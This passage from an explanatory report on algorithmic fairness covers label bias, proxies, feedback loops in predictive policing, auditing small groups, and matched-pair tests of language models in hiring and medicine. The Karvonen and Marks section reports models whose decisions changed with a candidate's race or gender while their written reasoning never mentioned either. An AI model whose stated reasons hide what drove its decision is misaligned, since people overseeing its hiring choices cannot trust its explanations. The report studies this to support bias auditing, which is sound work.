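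An auditor who tests the model against the same records will find nothing wrong with its calibration. Among people with a score of 0.16, 16 per cent have fraud on record, and among people with a score of 0.08, 8 per cent do. Group A scores twice as high as group B, but its recorded base rate is also twice as high, which seems to justify the difference. The audit counts the 120 people in group B who got away with fraud as honest claimants who correctly received low scores. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with the same pattern. As the bias in one group's labels increased, the model stayed calibrated to the biased labels but became less calibrated to the true ones.

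The remedy depends on why detection differs. If the only reason is that inspectors check group A more often, the agency can check claimants chosen at random and use only those results. If fraud in group B is harder to spot, perhaps because more of its members are paid in cash, random checks of the same quality will again find 16 and 8 per cent. The agency would then need more thorough checks, at least on a sample. Sometimes a better target is available. In one well-known American case, using health spending as the target instead of illness made black patients look healthier than they were.

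Some methods look for label bias without true labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests such methods on programs that outline objects in images, and advises treating the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong. A small set of carefully checked labels gives more direct confirmation. In hiring or university admissions, even a small set may be impossible to create, because people disagree about what a good candidate is.

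### Deleting the group column

The agency might delete the column that records each claimant's group. If nothing else in the files were related to group membership, this would work. With 240 recorded frauds among 2,000 people, the model would give everyone a score of 0.12, which is too low but equally low for both groups.

Real files contain proxies for group membership. Suppose 90 per cent of group A live in the north of the city and 90 per cent of group B live in the south, and that detection depends on group, not on address. The north then has 900 people from group A, with 144 frauds on record, and 100 from group B, with 8. Its recorded fraud rate is 15.2 per cent, and the south's is 8.8 per cent. A model that uses only the postcode therefore scores northerners 6.4 points higher than southerners, although the true rate is 20 per cent in both places. Four-fifths of the original 8-point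 gap remains because the share of residents who belong to group A differs by 80 points between north and south.

Deleting the postcode as well may not help much, since surnames, employers and schools can together reveal the same information. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much information about gender remained in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left out the gender field and converted CVs, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. A simple model could still recover gender almost perfectly. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, it would rank the man as more likely to be male 99.6 per cent of the time.

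They then tested how much label bias would pass through this route. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and Isley and colleagues treated these scores as correct. They added an average of *b* points to the men's scores, subtracted *b* from the women's and trained models on the result. A model that cannot see gender, but can infer from the text that an applicant is male with probability π, will learn to adjust the score by

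*b*π − *b*(1 − π) = *b*(2π − 1)

Isley and colleagues used language models to produce male and female versions of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and other cues. The inferred probability π was 0.91 higher on average for the male version. The added bias therefore gives the male version an advantage of 2*b* × 0.91. When *b* is one point, the model reproduces about 1.8 points of the two-point unearned advantage that men start with.

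More surprisingly, a model trained on the unaltered scores rated the female version 0.64 points higher, with a margin of error of 0.56. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something that mattered to admissions officers and was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a proxy for it. Models with more information, including how past students had performed, showed almost no such bias. Proxies can therefore produce a disparity even when the labels are fair. Amazon's experimental hiring program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that Amazon's past hiring decisions were biased. Isley and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the program lacked relevant information that was correlated with gender.

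Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied how these problems combine. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use, on subjects such as credit, reoffending and chest X-rays. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made proxies stronger or weaker by adding or removing columns. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Label bias together with proxies was far more harmful than leaving members of the group out of the training data. The benefits example suggests this may be because, without proxies, the missing frauds lower everybody's score, whereas with proxies the model can learn which people the agency tends to miss.

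Removing gendered words can fail because other signs of gender remain in the text. Developers can also remove everything in the embeddings that is correlated with gender, but this forces the groups' average scores to be equal and can penalise a group whose applicants really are stronger. Isley and colleagues propose choosing which information the model receives instead of which to remove. They wrote hundreds of criteria covering coursework, work experience and recommendation letters, had a language model score each application against them, and trained the admissions model on those scores alone. The students it selected were less unequal by group and better qualified, as measured by the original scores. The result is promising, but Isley and colleagues added the bias themselves and made it depend only on gender. If real admissions officers undervalued a kind of work experience that women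 more often have, a criterion for work experience could carry that bias into the new model.

### Outcomes nobody observed

Selective labels cause a different kind of error, which can occur even when every existing label is correct. Suppose 100 people with no credit history apply for loans. A loan officer interviews them and lends to the 20 who make the best impression, of whom 18 repay. Of the 80 she refuses, 40 would have repaid. If the bank's files leave out the interviews, a model trained on its loans will estimate that 90 per cent of people with no credit history repay, when the true figure is 58 per cent. The error favours these applicants at first, but the bank may lose money on them and stop lending to them.

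Statisticians can correct for this if the files contain everything the officer took into account, but not for a type of person who never got a loan or a type of defendant whom judges never released. Mitchell and colleagues describe two common ways to fill this gap. A developer can extend the pattern found among released defendants to those who were always detained, though models often do badly on cases unlike their training data. Or the developer can assume that all of these detained defendants would have committed a crime if released, which makes the judges' past decisions look perfect even if they were not.

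A more reliable approach is to collect some of the missing outcomes. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, argues for learning partly random decision rules directly, instead of fitting a predictive model and then applying a fixed threshold. A bank could lend to one in twenty of the applicants it would normally refuse and count each result twenty times. With 8,000 such applicants, the bank would make 400 extra loans, and if half of these borrowers defaulted, it would have 200 bad debts. A large bank might accept those losses to get the information. It is much harder to justify releasing defendants at random when a judge believes they are dangerous, so some outcomes will remain unknown.

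### When decisions create the next year's data

Retraining a model on the results of its own decisions can make an initial error grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process for software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police.

Ensign and colleagues pictured the police records as an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the area matching its colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If crime occurs on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the ideal split of patrols is 47.6 per cent for A and 52.4 per cent for B, on their assumption that patrols should be proportional to crime.

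If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the officer visits both areas equally often and 47.6 per cent of new balls are red. This is the right proportion, but the balls also determine where the officer goes next. Once 47.6 per cent of the balls are red, A gets only 47.6 per cent of the visits. Those visits also find slightly less crime than visits to B, so only 45.2 per cent of new balls are red. The share of red balls keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

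Even when crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including 90 to 10.

Police also learn about crime from residents, whose reports do not depend on where officers are, and this weakens the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. When their urn model was updated only with crime that officers discovered, it sent all patrols there. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives about 60 per cent, a fairly small error. However, when they simulated PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles used, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

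They correct for this by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police visit. If A gets 90 per cent of the patrols and B gets 10 per cent, the police drop 90 per cent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. If crime rates are equal, A adds 0.9 × 0.1 of its crime rate to the records and B adds 0.1 × 0.9, so the records for both areas grow equally. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the right proportions on average, though they still varied considerably.

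The correction accounts only for the number of visits and assumes that an officer who visits either area discovers crime at the true rate. If officers search people more readily in A, each visit there will produce more incidents and the corrected records will still exaggerate its crime. The proof and simulations show how a loop can develop but do not measure how far this has happened in any real police force.

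### Small groups and combinations of groups

Even with perfect labels, an auditor may have too few people to tell whether a model works equally well for everyone. If a model makes errors on 10 of the 50 people in a group, its error rate in the sample is 20 per cent. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) = 0.20 ± 0.11

The true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 31 per cent. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of this size is about 16 points, so an auditor could easily miss a real gap of 10. Quadrupling the number of people would only halve the margin, and a two-point margin for a single group would require more than 1,500 people.

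Groups become small quickly when auditors combine attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, so a sample of 4,000 people has an average of 50 in each. If auditors calculate a 95 per cent interval for each of the 80 groups, about four intervals will miss the true rate by chance.

Checking one attribute at a time avoids these small numbers but can miss a serious disparity. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues called this problem "fairness gerrymandering". A model could recommend applicants as follows, with 100 people in each combination:

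| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 | 10 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| White applicants | 10 | 50 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All applicants | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

The model selects 30 per cent each of men, women, black applicants and white applicants, but only 10 per cent each of black women and white men. American courts faced a similar problem before learned models were common. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by black women. The women could not prove sex discrimination because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination because black men had not.

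More data helps, but how much depends on where it is used. Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from their training data and found that this did less harm than commonly believed, perhaps because the same features often predict the outcome in both groups. They kept the group in the test data so that they could measure the harm. An auditor with a limited budget can similarly draw equal numbers from each combination of attributes instead of sampling in proportion to the population.

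Some combinations have too few members for even this to work. The auditor can then estimate a small group's rate from larger groups that overlap with it, but must assume how the attributes combine. In the table, an auditor who assumed that the effects of race and sex simply add up would estimate a selection rate of 30 per cent for black women, three times the true figure.

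## Controlled tests of models: what bias remains after correction

An auditor who has too few real applicants from a small group can use fictitious ones. In a matched-pair test, researchers give a model two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the outputs. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, explains that the method supports causal claims because every job-relevant detail stays the same. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

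In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to fourteen language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real American job postings, giving one profile in each pair a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black name. Each model then answered yes or no on whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, answered yes for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the black candidate in 443. Its invitation rate was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, higher for white candidates.

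The test measures how a name changes one model's answer to one prompt. It can't detect a disparity that comes from the rest of the file. The benefits model that used only postcodes would pass, because both versions of a claimant would have the same postcode. The test also doesn't show how many people lose a job, which depends on who applies and whether recruiters follow the recommendation. Names are also an imperfect signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, notes that they suggest social class as well. Because its Hispanic profiles also hinted at immigration status, it doesn't attribute the results for those profiles to race.

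### Separating bias from noise

Language models can give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical agent chose different actions in 8.7 per cent of pairs where the question was repeated unchanged. If changing the patient's race altered 8 per cent of that agent's actions, this would therefore not be evidence of bias.

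Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. They varied the patient's race and sex and compared each patient with a white man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 69 would have passed the usual 5 per cent test by chance alone. On 50 cases written by clinicians, nearly all the differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and an earlier, smaller study in the same paper could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white man got the higher opioid dose in 6 per cent of responses from one configuration and 93 per cent from another, although the software and prompt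 format also varied.

### Hiring tests from 2024 to 2026

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describe a study they carried out in 2024. They put 80 different names on 554 CVs and used three embedding models to compare the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job they selected the 10 per cent of CVs whose embeddings were most similar to the description's, then tested whether one group was over-represented. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison:

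| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | No significant difference | Tests favouring the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Black men and black women | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Black men and white men | 0 | 0 | 27 |

White names did better than black names in 85 per cent of tests overall. These are counts of tests, not applicants, so 27 out of 27 does not mean that the models rejected every black man, or even that the gap was large. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the black men's names. The rarity of the black names could therefore explain part of the racial gap, but it does not explain well the gap between black men and black women, whose names were about equally common.

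In the tests by Gao and colleagues, all thirteen chat models released since 2024 showed either no significant racial gap or one that favoured black candidates, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 favoured men, but ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they compared the newer models with only one from before 2024, GPT-3.5.

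A model that favours women for interviews may still assign them lower pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying gender and ethnicity but not work history, education or skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. The CVs also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When the male and female versions used the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Much of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives. Real CVs and references may also describe men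 and women differently, and a test that changes only names would miss the effect of those descriptions.

The results for age depend even more on the question. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in twelve languages whether they agreed with statements preferring older or younger workers, and all ten leaned towards older workers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) had models choose between two candidates. Its ten post-trained models were 1 to 13 points less likely to pick a candidate whose graduation date implied an age over 45 rather than under 35.

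These were different sets of models, but *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found the same contradiction when it applied ten tests to the same ten models. When the models chose between candidates, they favoured the younger one, but on the BiasLab questions they favoured the older. The tests could detect bias, but they did not reliably identify the same models as the most biased. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them could change results about as much as changing the applicants' race. An employer should therefore test a model on the task it will be given, because a different task may show bias in the opposite direction.

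### When the prompt becomes realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that telling a model not to discriminate brought bias close to zero in the kind of simple test earlier researchers had used. They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model, Mistral Small, went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

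It was hard to predict when the gaps would appear. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. All the gaps favoured black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on the careers page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference.

A recruiter who checked only the models' explanations would also have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which one model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either.

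### Preferences unrelated to existing stereotypes

Most tests look for human biases, but models can also have their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models produce new versions of 2,245 CVs written before generative AI was in wide use, and then compare the versions. After controlling for quality, the researchers found that models strongly favoured their own writing over the human original, with a bias of 67 to 82 per cent across the major models. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

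In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent. An audit based on names would not detect this bias, because it depends on which model wrote the CV rather than on the candidate's ethnic group or sex. It could still become a disparity between those groups if some have less access to the right software.

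In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago tested whether models would form preferences among invented groups. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, each time choosing among four candidates, one from each group (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). After each hire, the player learns whether it succeeded and earns a point if it did. Every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

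The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group was in particular types. The index is 0 if a group's hires are spread evenly over all four types, 1 if split evenly between two, and 2 if all in one. Random hiring gives an average of 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out exactly even. Human players averaged 0.84 and the leading models 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Across the sixteen models tested, the newer and larger ones within each family separated the groups more.

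The favoured groups changed from one run to the next, which suggests that the models did not learn these preferences in training. If an early Tufa doctor succeeded, the model kept choosing Tufa doctors. This resembles the police patrols that kept returning to wherever they had already found crime. However, any sequence of choices in the game earns 36 points on average, so a player who always hires Tufa doctors can expect the same score as one who mixes the groups. When success was less likely, most models mixed the groups more.

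General appeals to fairness helped only sometimes. The most effective change was adding a bonus to the reward that shrank each time the player hired from the same group for the same type of job. Almost all the models then mixed the groups more evenly than random hiring would. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ in their chances of success at each job.

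### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Developers of conventional models can correct for bias at several points, starting with the data. Reweighting counts some records more than others so that the label is no longer related to group membership. In the benefits agency's files, 12 per cent of all claimants have fraud on record, so each group of 1,000 should have 120 recorded frauds. Group A has 160 and group B has 80. The developer therefore counts each recorded fraud in A as 0.75 of a case and each one in B as 1.5, and adjusts the remaining records slightly to keep the groups the same size. The model then scores north and south equally, at 0.12, and the 6.4-point gap disappears.

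This is the right result because the two groups commit fraud at the same rate. If group A committed twice as much fraud, its records could look identical, and the same weights would erase a true difference. The developer needs outside evidence to know which situation applies.

A second approach leaves the records alone and changes what the fitting procedure tries to achieve. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, it minimises

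error + λ × gap

where the gap is any disparity the developer chooses to measure, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose one model is wrong 15 per cent of the time with a 12-point gap in selection rates, and another is wrong 16 per cent of the time with a 4-point gap. The procedure chooses the second model once λ exceeds one-eighth. The developer still has to decide which gap to reduce, since the impossibility theorems rule out removing all of them. The search by Bell and colleagues, which usually succeeded, shows only the best that constraints can achieve, because it used the true outcomes. A model that meets a constraint on past applicants may not meet it on new ones.

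The third approach sets different thresholds for different groups. In the earlier hiring example, the model recommended 180 of 600 men and 70 of 400 women. Raising the men's threshold and lowering the women's until 17 places moved from men to women would bring the women's selection rate to four-fifths of the men's. If the men who lost their places each had a 50 per cent chance of performing well, and the women who gained them had a 45 per cent chance, the employer would expect to lose less than one good performer out of 150. The loss is small because the change affects only people near the thresholds. But since 1991 Title VII has prohibited American employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex, so they can't use this method even when the loss is small.

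### Post-training and edits inside the model

Language models need other methods, because an employer usually buys one that is already trained. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. The post-trained models relied more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy. In two models, a gap of about 7 points against black candidates almost disappeared. But bias against older candidates increased in eight of the ten, and the average shift was 3.6 points.

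Post-training also made the models agree more. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the competitor. Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent (20.1 per cent for the older candidates and 14.5 per cent for the younger). Much of the agreement is probably legitimate, because better judges will more often reject the same weak candidate. But someone whom one employer rejects unfairly can apply to another with different biases, and this is less likely to work if employers all use similar models.

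Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can try to remove information about group membership there. At each step, a language model represents its text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Karvonen and Marks averaged these points over texts about men and over texts about women. The line from one average to the other gives a direction *u* that corresponds to gender, and *b* is the midpoint between the two averages along it. While the model reads a CV, each point *v* is replaced by

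*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

This moves the point to the midpoint along the gender direction and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. If texts about men average 6 along the gender direction and texts about women average 2, every CV moves to 4. They did the same for race.

In four open models, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, even with realistic prompts. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

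Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. They used a more elaborate procedure to find where the models represented race, then averaged those representations across applicants. This reduced bias in Google's Gemma 2B by 37 to 57 per cent. But the correction could fail when they changed the format of the prompt or stated the applicant's race outright.

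Their experiments also show why a bias score should never be read alone. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in university admissions raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it that affirmative action should not affect the decision reduced the score to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Correcting bias often reduces accuracy only slightly, which supports a more optimistic view of correction. Two models can each be wrong about 150 of 1,000 applicants, but not the same 150, so equally accurate models can differ in their disparity between groups. A developer can produce many such models by changing the variables, the type of model or the random starting point, and then choose the one with the smallest disparity. The hiring-assessment company pymetrics built this kind of search into its product. These alternatives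 also matter under Title VII, because an employer that has shown its procedure to be job-related can still lose a case if it refuses an alternative that serves its purpose with less adverse impact.

Sometimes a fairer model is also better, as with the criteria-based admissions model of Isley and colleagues. This is most likely when the original model lacks relevant information or has learned from biased labels. When an accurate model already uses good data, the trade-off that Matsui Smola and Smola proved limits how far any search can reduce disparity.

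A search can also find a model that only looks fairer. Suppose fifty models all have a true gap of 10 points in selection rates, and the developer measures each on 400 men and 400 women. Each measurement would have a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the fifty measured gaps would typically be about 3 points. The developer would choose that model, but its gap among new applicants would be about 10 points. Testing the chosen model on people who played no part in the search reveals the error.

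A further problem with language models is that their bias ranking depends on the test. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* implies that an employer who picks the least biased model on a public test may not have picked the least biased one for its own task. A search that considers only race and gender could also select a model with a larger gap between age groups.

### Scores near the ceiling

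Developers often test new models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. An item might describe an older man and a younger man at a bank and ask which one forgot his password. If the text doesn't say who forgot, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other items state the answer, to test whether the model follows the stereotype anyway. Wu and colleagues note that newer and larger models consistently do better on benchmarks like this, the opposite of the trend in their hiring game.

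A perfect score on 1,000 such questions is good evidence that the model gets fewer than about 0.3 per cent of questions of the same kind wrong. It is much weaker evidence about hiring, partly because an employer with one vacancy can't accept "nobody can tell" as an answer. Once most models score close to 100 per cent, developers can no longer use the benchmark to distinguish between them, though a sudden drop in score would still show that a new version had got worse.

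Differences reappear when questions are less direct. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models could pass explicit tests and still show implicit bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced the group labels in BBQ-style questions with characteristics that only suggest a group. Models still did well when the text supplied the answer, but stereotyped answers became more common when it did not. Larger models were not necessarily less biased. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest bias score among the open models, 0.39, while Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.23.

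## Outcome data from systems in use

Tests with invented applicants show how a model responds to a name or a phrase, but not what happened to real applicants. To study those outcomes, researchers need records from systems in use, which vendors rarely share. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, the hiring-assessment company that searched for less discriminatory models. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

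Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To train a model for a job, pymetrics had the employer choose at least 50 people who already did that job, and contrasted their game play with random profiles from its database. The score therefore measured how much an applicant played like the chosen employees. Pymetrics recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2 per cent of applicants. A position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for staff to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection.

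Pymetrics's games did not explicitly contain information about race or sex, and the company tried to debias every model it built. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

### One rate for the vendor or one for each job

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of black applicants. The black rate is 90 per cent of the white rate, above the 80 per cent threshold of the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had published similar results earlier.

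But people apply for particular jobs, and a pooled rate can hide what happens in each. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, with 100 white and 100 black applicants for each:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate as share of higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 62.5% |
| Second job | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 62.5% |
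| Both jobs | 130 of 200 (65%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 100% |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one against black applicants and the other against white applicants, yet the vendor's overall figures are perfectly equal.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact on black applicants in 10.62 per cent of the positions they could test, and on Asian applicants in 5.32 per cent. These positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from black applicants and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's summary for general readers, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the latter two figures as percentages of applicants, but the paper's figures are percentages of applications. The share of black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.70 per cent.

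If black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives 29,320 more recommendations and an average gap of 25 points.

Bommasani and colleagues ran hundreds of tests, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 per cent. Without it, they would have found adverse impact on black applicants in 17.6 per cent of positions.

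Unlike in the example with two jobs, few positions in the real data had gaps in the opposite direction, and only four showed adverse impact on white applicants. The pooled figures looked acceptable mainly because most applications went to positions with smaller gaps, which outweighed the large ones. Even grouping positions by type of occupation hid the problem almost everywhere except in architecture and engineering.

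Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose a model recommends 80 per cent of applicants from both groups for the first job and 50 per cent from both for the second. If 150 of 200 white applicants choose the first job and 150 of 200 black applicants choose the second, the pooled rates are 72.5 and 57.5 per cent, which just fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor checking whether a model treats groups differently should therefore start with the separate jobs, whatever the pooled figure.

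Very few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone. Combining race and sex gave higher figures than race alone. In the combined analysis, 43.84 per cent of black women's applications and 35.43 per cent of black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their subgroup. Part of the increase comes from the method, which compares each subgroup with the most successful of a larger number of groups.

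Only 40.2 per cent of applicants stated their race, and employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the people affected, since they had to leave out positions with too few answers. The totals are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't.

The records also contain no measure of job performance, so they cannot show whether the models chose good workers or whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good ones. They also do not show why the debiasing fell short. One possible reason is that the people on whom pymetrics tested its models differed from later applicants.

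### People whom every model rejected

A vendor with many clients can also turn down the same person repeatedly. The vendor pymetrics stored each applicant's game play and reused it for 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at several employers. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant to both would have received the same score twice.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with those expected if each position's rejection rate stayed the same but its decisions were independent of the others. The observed rates were higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if applicants had an independent 50 per cent chance of rejection at each position, about 6 per cent of those applying to four and 0.1 per cent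 of those applying to ten would be rejected from all of them.

The 4 per cent figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people. About 84 per cent of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, so they could not be rejected repeatedly in these data.

To separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary agreement about weak candidates, Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics results with an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is less informative than it looks because the economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing,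 which removes the differences in quality that would make real employers agree. The pymetrics results show that rejections cluster on the same people, but without a measure of applicants' ability, nobody can say how much of the clustering is a mistake.

pymetrics also let the researchers try something that is impossible with human recruiters. The company ran a random sample of applicants through its other models, and 939 of them received results from all 495 models. Every one got at least some recommendations, and the least successful got 52. People whom every model rejected in practice had therefore applied to the wrong positions, at least as far as the software was concerned. But nobody applies for 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each person to models that had some applicants in common with the ones the person had really faced, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total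 rejection below 0.1 per cent. With independent decisions it would have taken 10.

These results come from one vendor and one unusual kind of test. The records end in December 2022, before employers commonly used large language models to screen applicants, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's tools. The lesson about measuring each job separately applies whatever the technology.

### A health score that predicted spending

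An older study of real outcomes had a separate measure of what the score was supposed to find, which the pymetrics records lacked. American hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex health needs extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the model's scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

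Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because the developers had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for need, and black patients received less care for the same illnesses. The difference in cost was about $1,800 a year, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

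Two ordinary checks would have missed this. A calibration check would have shown that black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. A comparison of selection rates would have shown that the model selected black patients at a higher rate than white patients, since black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, and were under-represented only relative to how ill they were.

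Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of selected patients to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the number of illnesses as the measure of need, and a different measure would give a different share.

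The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own national data from nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Optum and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this reduced the bias by more than 80 per cent on one measure. This large improvement was possible because hospitals already held better information about illness than the developers had used.

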